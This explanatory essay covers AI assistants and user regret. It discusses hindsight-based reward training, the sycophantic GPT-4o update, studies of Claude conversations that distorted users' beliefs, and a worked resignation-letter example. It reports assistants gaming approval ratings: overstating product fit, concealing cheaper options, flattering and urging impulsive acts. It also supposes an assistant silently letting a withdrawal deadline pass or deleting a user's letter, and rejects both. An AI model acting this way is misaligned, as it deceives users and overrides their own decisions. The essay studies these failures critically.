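Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that an assistant's answer shapes the user's forecast of how well a choice will turn out. Suppose a television that meets her needs is worth 1 to her and one that doesn't is worth −1. If the answer leaves her 95 percent sure that the television will meet her needs, she expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and gives a high rating. If the real chance is 30 percent, the television's expected value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant can get a higher rating by finding her a better television or by making her more confident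 in a bad one, and a reward model trained on these ratings cannot distinguish the two.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the outcome before they rate. Real outcomes take time to arrive, and it would be hard to justify letting people buy bad products to collect training data, so the researchers simulate the outcome with a language model. The simulation uses the facts about the product, not the conversation, so nothing the assistant tells the customer can make the simulated television any better.

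They tried this on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, mainly in the role of shop assistant. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and judged the service. Each scenario offered three products of one kind, each with a price and eight features that the assistant could see and the customer could not. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The judge compared conversations from two shops and picked the more satisfying one. In standard training it picked right after the conversations, while in hindsight training it first learned whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement. Each version of the training used 10,000 comparisons.

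Liang and colleagues calculated a "true utility" to measure how well customers really did. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product fails the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

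With one common training algorithm, standard training gave Llama-2-7B a satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight training gave a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but a higher true utility, 0.18. In the scenario with the 8K televisions, a standard model recommended a third set, at $1,010, as the cheapest with 8K, although its listing didn't give a resolution. A hindsight model recommended the $1,438 set.

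The effect also extended beyond shopping. On a test of spotting invented answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57 percent before any of this training, 50 percent after standard training and 58 percent after hindsight training, although the training used only shop conversations. Hindsight training also worked with a weaker simulator. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model did.

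### What 200 shoppers said before and after

Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each person one shopping task with a specific requirement. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant that had standard training, and half used one that had hindsight training. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

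| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either assistant, or a very slight reason to prefer the worse one. Immediate ratings had no detectable relation to how well people had actually done under standard training, but the two were correlated under hindsight training, presumably because what the assistant told people was more often true.

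But between the two ratings, people learned a fact about the product. Someone who needed 8K and believed the assistant found out that the television didn't have it. Nobody had misjudged how much they would enjoy 8K, and since there was no actual television, nobody could have gotten used to owning one. In the terms used earlier for the woman's resignation, these shoppers had a false belief rather than a wrong forecast of feeling. The study is good evidence that training on immediate approval rewards false claims that the user can't check, but it is no evidence that hindsight training would correct impact bias or projection bias.

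To do that, the simulator would have to predict how the buyer feels in six months, which is much harder than checking a feature list. A language model learns largely from what people write, and healthy people write about dialysis as though it were unbearable. The model might learn these mistaken forecasts and present them as hindsight. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated judge with people, and it agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios. But they only tested which shop's service people preferred, not how people felt about a purchase later.

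A second problem is that people see in hindsight only what happened to them. In another scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight model recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable option and left out a $770 one that also had adjustable racks. The customer would find that the racks adjust and be content. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices, because the judge never sees the products the customer didn't buy. The problem is worse with a resignation, because nobody can know what the job would have been like if she had stayed.

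Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of the future, the comparison between two assistants can be off by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor for each further step, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values a single step can have. Suppose that a step is a month, γ is 0.9, and each month is worth between 0 and 1, so that a whole future is worth at most 10. A comparison made at three months can then be off by up to 6.6, at one year by 2.5 and at three years by 0.2. Most errors will be far smaller than these limits, but a three-month comparison guarantees little. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, so it gives no guarantee in a case like Bob's, where the AI changes what he likes and the final reward is favorable.

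### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users. It began a full rollback the following Monday. According to OpenAI, the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It would probably have encouraged a woman who came home on a Friday night and wanted to resign.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

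Before the launch, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Immediate approval had therefore misled the company twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked.

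This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it includes no figures. Several changes went in together, so the effect of the thumbs ratings alone is unclear. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead. That would probably help more with flattery that people see through after a week than with flattery they never see through.

### When people approve afterwards and are still wrong

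Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations between real users and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. In some, the assistant confirmed that a user was the victim of an organised conspiracy. In others, it declared a user's partner toxic and told her to leave, or wrote a whole courtship's worth of messages for her to send word for word.

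Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, and people tend to bring decisions like the woman's to those conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions. This is what we would expect if immediate approval rewards an assistant for telling people what they want to hear.

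They then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral verdict, and the conversation showed that they regretted it, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and come back to complain that "it wasn't me". But when users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average. People who had adopted conspiracy theories with the assistant's encouragement had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships and confronted the supposed conspirators, and most still believed the theories.

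Later approval therefore reveals a mistake only if the person has found out about it. Suppose the assistant had agreed on Friday night that the woman's manager was plotting to get rid of her, when he wasn't. By June she might be glad she left. Her immediate and hindsight ratings would both be high, and both would rest on the same false belief. In the shopping study people learned the truth because the researchers told them, but in ordinary life there is often nobody to do that.

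The comparison has some weaknesses. The classifiers partly recognised harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, so poor ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. The data leave out people who regretted something but never went back to tell Claude. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations are probably unusual too. The classifiers came within one severity level of human judges more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

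Training need not favour the answers that users rate highly, either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into bad answers of this kind. For each, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the rate of bad answers much in either direction, even though users appeared to prefer them.

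### Asking again two days later

The simplest way to get a hindsight rating is to ask the person again, but few developers do. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects these ratings. After someone talks to a chatbot about a trip, for example, the extension prompts her to rate the answer. It then monitors her email, and when a message arrives that closely matches the conversation, such as a hotel booking, it shows her the old answer and prompts her to rate it again.

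Over two weeks, eight people rated answers twice, about 44 hours apart on average, producing 71 pairs of ratings. Trust in the answer changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them. Ratings of relevance changed in 54 pairs and fell in 36 of them. In interviews, one participant described telling colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT had said, then learning from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another reconsidered a school project after reading several papers and raised his ratings.

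The evidence is weak. The fall in trust could easily be chance, because it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and the changes on the four other scales that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested did not. More than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, where the outcome is rarely a matter of feeling. A matching email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. And if most first ratings were near the top of the scale, they had more room to fall than to rise.

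Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one should have seen it coming. Someone whose hotel turned out to be noisy may give a lower rating to advice that was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. Training on that later rating would penalize the assistant for bad luck.

### Answers that change when nothing has happened

Ratings from two dates are also hard to compare because people change their answers anyway. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They repeated 74 percent of the choices they had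 first called "much better", but only 59 percent of those they had called "slightly better".

If everyone had a settled preference and each judgement missed it one time in five, two judgements would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, if we ignore people who moved to "about the same". About a third of ratings would therefore change through noise alone. A company that asked for ratings again after three days and found that a third had changed could not yet tell whether the changes reflected how the answers turned out. It would first need repeat ratings from a comparison group who had not acted on the answers. The direction of the changes would be more informative than their number.

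People change their answers to more serious questions too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their past drinking. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, including six that appeared twice. The five sessions took up to two weeks, and the researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three.

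On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when almost everything favoured one patient and least consistent when some considerations favoured one patient and some the other. No one received a kidney, so the changes can't have come from seeing how a choice turned out. The participants were lay people, and transplant doctors might be more consistent.

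When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers, the error rate in predicting choices was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both their answers and their apparent reasons than for people who were steady in both. For the unsteady group, the models also did worse the further a question came after the session they had learned from, and this was clear for three of the four sessions tested. If the woman's preferences are similarly unsteady, an assistant that learned them in January could predict her choices less well by March.

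About half of the participants relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought or getting tired, and their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, so their inconsistency did not cancel out over many raters, as random wavering would. Removing the most inconsistent raters from two existing collections of human ratings of AI reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

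Ghafouri and colleagues think that some of these people had no opinion to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a question they have no view on, often out of politeness, and answer it differently the next time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives the same answer on another day and to a reworded question, and whether that answer predicts what she does, before treating it as a preference. They accept that many ratings would pass, especially when one answer is plainly better than the other. Removing inconsistent raters risks losing views worth having, since someone may be inconsistent because she sees both sides of a hard case.

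A hindsight rating needs the same checks as an immediate one. If the woman says in June that the assistant gave her bad advice, a developer would want to know whether she would say the same in July, and whether she would say it if asked about the advice rather than her last few months.

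## Asking and acting when the principal may be wrong about the future

Telling a principal that she will probably regret a choice, while leaving the decision to her, helps only if the assistant's forecast adds something to her own. Psychologists have compared people's predictions of their own feelings with what a stranger or a relative could tell them. More recently, researchers have tested how well language models predict individuals, though mostly on questions easier than whether someone will regret a choice.

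### What a stranger's report is worth

Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked 25 undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile with details such as his age, home town and favourite film, while the others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. The women who saw only the rating predicted their enjoyment more accurately. The same was true of 88 students who predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60 percent.

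National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* quotes Gilbert's explanation that people disagree very little about what is pleasant, and neighbours disagree even less. The stranger's rating may also help because she is reporting a feeling rather than forecasting one, so neither focalism nor the forecaster's present mood can distort it. Her rating also shows roughly how enjoyable such dates are. A woman who expects to rate every date 80 will predict more accurately after seeing a 55, even if that rating gives her no information about this particular man.

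According to Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), someone else's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide than any knowledge of the experience itself. That goes too far, since a vegetarian choosing a restaurant would learn more from the menu than from another diner's enjoyment. The result also applies poorly to a woman deciding whether to resign. In the study, another woman had dated the same man, but nobody else has left this woman's job with her savings and her manager. The nearest substitutes are people who left similar jobs.

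The students and a group of independent judges all believed the profile would be the better guide. So a principal may ignore useful evidence from an assistant about how other people fared.

### Relatives, and software that might replace them

Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that tested how well relatives and other surrogates can answer. Patients said what treatment they would choose in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates guessed what they had said. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them as surrogate, or when the two had discussed treatment preferences beforehand.

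An accuracy of 68 percent is modest for someone who has known the patient for decades, since a coin flip would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. William Smucker and colleagues found in 2000 that guessing the most common preference predicted elderly patients' wishes as well as asking the surrogates those patients had chosen. Surrogates err partly because of projection. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' guesses resembled their own wishes more closely than the patients'.

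These studies measured how well relatives predict what a patient says now about an imagined illness. A relative who scored 100 percent would match the patient's stated intention even if it rested on a mistake about life on dialysis.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate what someone of a patient's age, sex and circumstances would choose. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model adapted to one patient using material such as her emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions. It would estimate what she would say if she could.

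The main objection is that a good guess may still fail to respect the patient. Nathaniel Sharadin links this to a problem in law. Most people would hesitate to hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because it owns 80 percent of the buses in town, and a prediction from statistics about similar patients seems to rest on the same kind of evidence. Stephen John argues that respecting someone's autonomy takes more than putting her in the right category. A model trained on the patient's own letters partly avoids these objections, because its evidence is about her. Defenders of prediction can also reply that a relative's guess is not the patient's choice either, and is wrong about a third of the time.

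The woman who wants to resign can speak for herself, so an assistant does not need to substitute a prediction for her answer. It would tell her the prediction instead. A forecast that is right 70 percent of the time is a poor replacement for a person's decision, but it may be useful for her to hear.

### Language models as forecasters

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the model matched 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own first answers, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as they were.

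Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues had less success in 2025. In 19 studies, they compared each person's answers with those of a model given extensive existing data about that person. The correlation averaged about 0.2. The personal data helped the models tell people apart, but did little to help them predict a person's exact answers. The models in both projects are now well behind the best, so current ones may do better.

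Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When the models rated one sum at a time, even small sums often drew nearly the strongest possible rating. Eight of the nine models given the usual assistant training rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25.

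When two of the models rated all the sums together in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the tilt towards gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other. A model that had not been trained as an assistant also showed the tilt, so the tilt may come from the training text. Marks and Vollberg suggest that people use more positive words than negative ones even though bad events usually affect them more. The models' choices between gambles mostly followed expected value, and their ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did.

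Marks and Vollberg asked for first-person ratings, not predictions of a user's feelings, and they name such predictions as a next step. If an assistant's predictions behaved the same way, it would overrate the woman's relief at leaving when it considered that relief and her lost salary in separate steps, but might not when it considered them together. Considering them together isn't obviously the right fix, because she will live with one outcome at a time.

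None of these studies compares an AI's forecasts of people's later preferences with the people's own forecasts. Researchers could ask several hundred people who are about to change jobs how they expect to feel in a year and whether they expect to stand by the choice, have an AI make the same predictions about each person, and check both against what the people say a year later. Until researchers run a study like this, an assistant's belief that it can predict a user's later preferences better than she can is a guess.

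### Asking what the request is for

An assistant can also improve its principal's request without forecasting anything, by asking the reasons for it. If the woman says she wants to leave because she can't stand another month with her manager, a transfer to another department might serve her purpose, but it wouldn't if she mentions the false accounts. The closest experimental support is the exam study, in which clarifying questions improved students' forecasts of their mood.

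The drawback is that people can produce reasons on demand. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had never made. The woman's first answer on Friday night may be just as unfounded, and an assistant that treats it as her real purpose could base the rest of the conversation on it.

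### Reporting how others fared

The evidence on strangers' reports favours telling her what happened to people like her, and so does the finding that healthy people judge illness more accurately when prompted to think about adaptation. But the assistant has to choose which people and which results to report. Levitt's coin-tossers were happier six months after a major change, which favours the letter, while British workers who moved down the occupational ladder were unhappy for years. An assistant that reported only the British result would be arguing for caution.

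Paul and Healy's doubt about parents' reports also applies to reports from people who have resigned. Since the speed-daters trusted the profile over the number, she may well reply that she is different, and sometimes she will be right.

### Asking in more than one state

Asking her again when she is calm, as is usually advised, reduces the error from projection bias but does not remove it. Suppose again that a month in her job is worth 5 to her when she is her usual self and −10 when she feels as she does on Friday, and that one week in four is like this one. An average month is then worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−10) = 1.25. If the formula for projection bias gives her present state a weight of 0.4, she predicts on Friday that a month will be worth 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.25. On a calm Sunday she predicts 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.75. The Sunday prediction is closer to the true average but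 too high, because when she is calm she underestimates how bad the bad weeks are.

If the assistant asked her once a week for a month, and one of the four weeks was bad, the average of her answers would be (3 × 2.75 − 3.25) / 4 = 1.25, which is exactly right. Under this simple model, the result holds for any weight on the present state, as long as the moments of asking resemble the months to come. This is a reason to ask her in bad states as well as good ones. Even two answers help, because if she wants to leave on both Friday and Sunday, her mood probably isn't the reason.

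Asking the principal the same question each week takes time and patience, and she may stick to her first answer to be consistent, as the students who priced mugs perhaps did. The method also corrects only projection bias. If she overestimates how much a new job will change her life whatever mood she is in, she will give the same wrong answer each week.

### Waiting

The field evidence for simple delay is better. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states as they introduced or dropped waiting periods for buying handguns. In 2017 they estimated that the delays cut gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by less. Buyers could still get a gun a few days later, so the result suggests that some of them no longer wanted to use it.

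Few requests to an assistant are like these. A delay burdens everyone whose request was sound, and it may harm the people it seems meant to help. If the woman decided in January and has put off the conversation ever since, a two-week delay gives her two more weeks to avoid it.

### Choosing a step that can be undone

She could ask for unpaid leave before she resigns. In *The hedonic expectancy gap*, Burge (2026) proposes a similar procedure for people who want to change a health habit but dread starting. The person writes down a rating of how pleasant or unpleasant she expects the first step to be, tries a small, limited version of it, rates the experience immediately, and compares the two ratings. Burge wants the forecast in writing because people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and so learn little from being wrong. Burge offers no data on the procedure.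 Two weeks of leave is also an imperfect test of life without the job, since leave is pleasant partly because it ends.

A more surprising drawback is that people like an outcome less when they can still change it. In *Decisions and revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students each give up one of their prints. Some could swap the print they kept for the other, and others could not. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the print, but those who could still swap liked theirs less. A further study suggested that the chance to change one's mind interferes with the coping that normally makes people content with what they have. Most people nevertheless wanted that chance.

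If developers reward an assistant for its principal's later satisfaction, they give it a slight incentive to favor choices she cannot reverse. The assistant could post the letter, let the deadline for withdrawing it pass without telling her, and get a better rating in June. That people are happier with choices they cannot reverse is some reason not to keep every option open forever. It is a weak reason to close one before she knows whether she has made a serious mistake, because the effect concerned how much students liked a photograph.

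### Rules the principal sets in advance

The woman could tell the assistant in a quiet week how to treat instructions she gives in a bad one. For example, she could ask it to always wait two nights before sending a letter of resignation. This is a milder version of the arrangement Ulysses made with his crew.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) reports that 28 percent accepted. After a year, savings had grown by about 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. But people who set a rule in advance also have to forecast what they will do later. In a later experiment in the Philippines, Anett John offered people a contract to make regular deposits, with a penalty they chose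 themselves if they stopped. Of those who signed up, 55 percent defaulted and paid the penalty.

An assistant's rules need not cost the principal money, and she can be free to cancel them, though they then restrain her less. They still give her an easy way to settle beforehand how much interference she will tolerate, which she knows better than any developer does.

### The resignation with invented numbers

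All the numbers in this example are invented. The letter is a mistake if a correct forecast would have changed the woman's mind, and p is the probability of that. She loses 100 points if she resigns by mistake and can't undo it. She loses 20 if she is talked out of a sound resignation, since she can resign later, and 15 if she is made to wait a month when she was right to leave.

The assistant's four possible responses differ in how often they prevent a mistake, how often they delay a sound decision, and how much the principal dislikes being second-guessed.

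| Response | Mistakes stopped | Sound resignations put off | Cost of being second-guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letter without comment | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Give one warning on Friday, then do as she says | 20% | 5% | 1 |
| Warn her and ask again on Sunday | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Suggest waiting a month | 60% | All, by a month | 4 |

The expected loss from each response is the burden of second-guessing, plus the expected harm from mistakes that get through, plus the expected harm to sound decisions. For the Sunday question, this is 4 + p × 0.6 × 100 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 20 = 6 + 58p. The expected loss is 100p for sending, 2 + 79p for one warning and 19 + 25p for waiting.

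Comparing these shows that the assistant should send the letter without comment if p is below about 0.10, warn her once if it is between 0.10 and 0.19, ask again on Sunday if it is between 0.19 and 0.39, and suggest waiting if it is higher. Asking on Sunday won't delay the letter, because it isn't due to go until Monday.

The next table shows the expected losses in four situations, with the best response in bold. In the second, her employer will let her withdraw the letter within a month, so the loss from a mistake is only 15 points, for embarrassment. In the last two, the assistant forecasts a 30 percent chance of a mistake, but only 6 percent of people who send such letters make one. There, p is 0.18, halfway between the two figures, if the assistant's forecasts deserve half weight, and 0.06 if they are worthless.

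| Response | p = 0.30, cannot be undone | p = 0.30, can be undone | Forecast deserves half weight, p = 0.18 | Forecast worthless, p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 30.0 | **4.5** | 18.0 | **6.0** |
| Warn once | 25.7 | 5.3 | **16.2** | 6.7 |
| Ask again | **23.4** | 8.1 | 16.4 | 9.5 |
| Suggest waiting | 26.5 | 16.3 | 23.5 | 20.5 |

If she can withdraw the letter, the assistant should send it without comment, even though it thinks a mistake is just as likely as before. Suppose that being able to change her mind makes her enjoy the result less, as it did for the photography students, and that this raises the loss by 3 points, from 4.5 to 7.5. That is still far below 23.4. Finding out whether her employer would take her back may therefore be the most useful thing the assistant can do on Friday.

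When the assistant's forecast is weak, it also does best to say nothing, or at most to warn once. But to judge this, it needs to know how good its forecasts are, and in most areas of life it has no record to check.

The answer also depends on her temperament. If she loses 8 points from being asked again instead of 4, one warning is better than the Sunday question even when p is 0.30. The size of the decision matters most. If she would lose 5 points from a mistaken dinner booking, the Sunday question could save her at most 2 points and she would lose 4 from being asked, so it would not be worth asking, whatever the forecast.

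The calculation has a fault that changing the numbers wouldn't fix, because it counts only how things turn out for her and leaves out whose decision it was. Suppose the assistant could quietly delete the letter, with a loss of 60 points if she was right to leave. Once p passes about 0.48, deleting it has the lowest expected loss of any option. The calculation can help the assistant choose how to raise the matter with her, but it can't show that the assistant may decide for her.

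The percentages of mistakes stopped have a similar problem. A more persuasive assistant would stop more mistakes, so it would score higher. A misleading warning that worked would also count as an improvement unless the calculation included a penalty for misleading the principal.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the leading developers have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both deal with this problem.

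Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes a person's immediate desires, or what she wants from this exchange, from the final goals behind them. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and not to assume too much about what someone "really" wants. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, and respect her right to make decisions within her own life. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only her, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy.

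Some of Anthropic's advice on longer tasks closely fits the invented example. Claude should look for ways to ask questions without stopping work and to make its choices reversible. It should take special care before a destructive step, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. In the example, that moment is just before the resignation letter goes out, which favours confirming on Sunday evening rather than Friday night.

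OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, which warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond if she had information she lacks or more time to think. In OpenAI's example, she might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her reflect, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made.

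Both companies have therefore adopted something close to the middle position, but they differ over why the model should care. Anthropic wants Claude to be concerned for the user's wellbeing. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue independently. Its models should follow instructions in a fixed order of authority, even where some people would dislike the result. OpenAI reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the good, the company would be deciding moral questions for everybody.

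The difference would seldom show in the resignation case, but it might if the woman said she expected to be miserable and wanted to leave anyway. A model that raises regret only to help her reflect would have no reason to say more, because she has already reflected. One that also cares about her flourishing would still have a reason, and only its respect for her autonomy would hold it back.

Neither company says how confident a model should be before it mentions regret, or how many times it may ask. OpenAI writes only "when appropriate". Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. The angry email seems to be one of these examples, since regret is likely, the email can't be recalled, and a warning takes seconds. In the resignation case with a half-trusted forecast, a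 single warning and a second question were almost equally good, and the email example doesn't help to choose between them. A fixed threshold in the document would not be much better, because the answer depended heavily on how much one woman disliked being asked. It would make more sense to let users set the threshold themselves.

Both documents also appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses this standard to decide which kinds of reliance on Claude are acceptable. But an assistant that helps a user reflect also influences what she concludes. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering her, even if it means well, and that people have to discover their values for themselves. This is a reason for the assistant to prefer asking open questions to giving advice.

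They also describe a failure that neither a good forecast nor a careful warning would prevent. A person may understand the facts about a plan to clear a forest, and know what she thinks of it, but be too busy to write to the authorities. So she has an AI draft her comment, and the comment doesn't express her view. The woman who resigns faces the same risk if the assistant wrote her letter. When the assistant asks her on Sunday whether she still wants to send the letter, it should show her the text.
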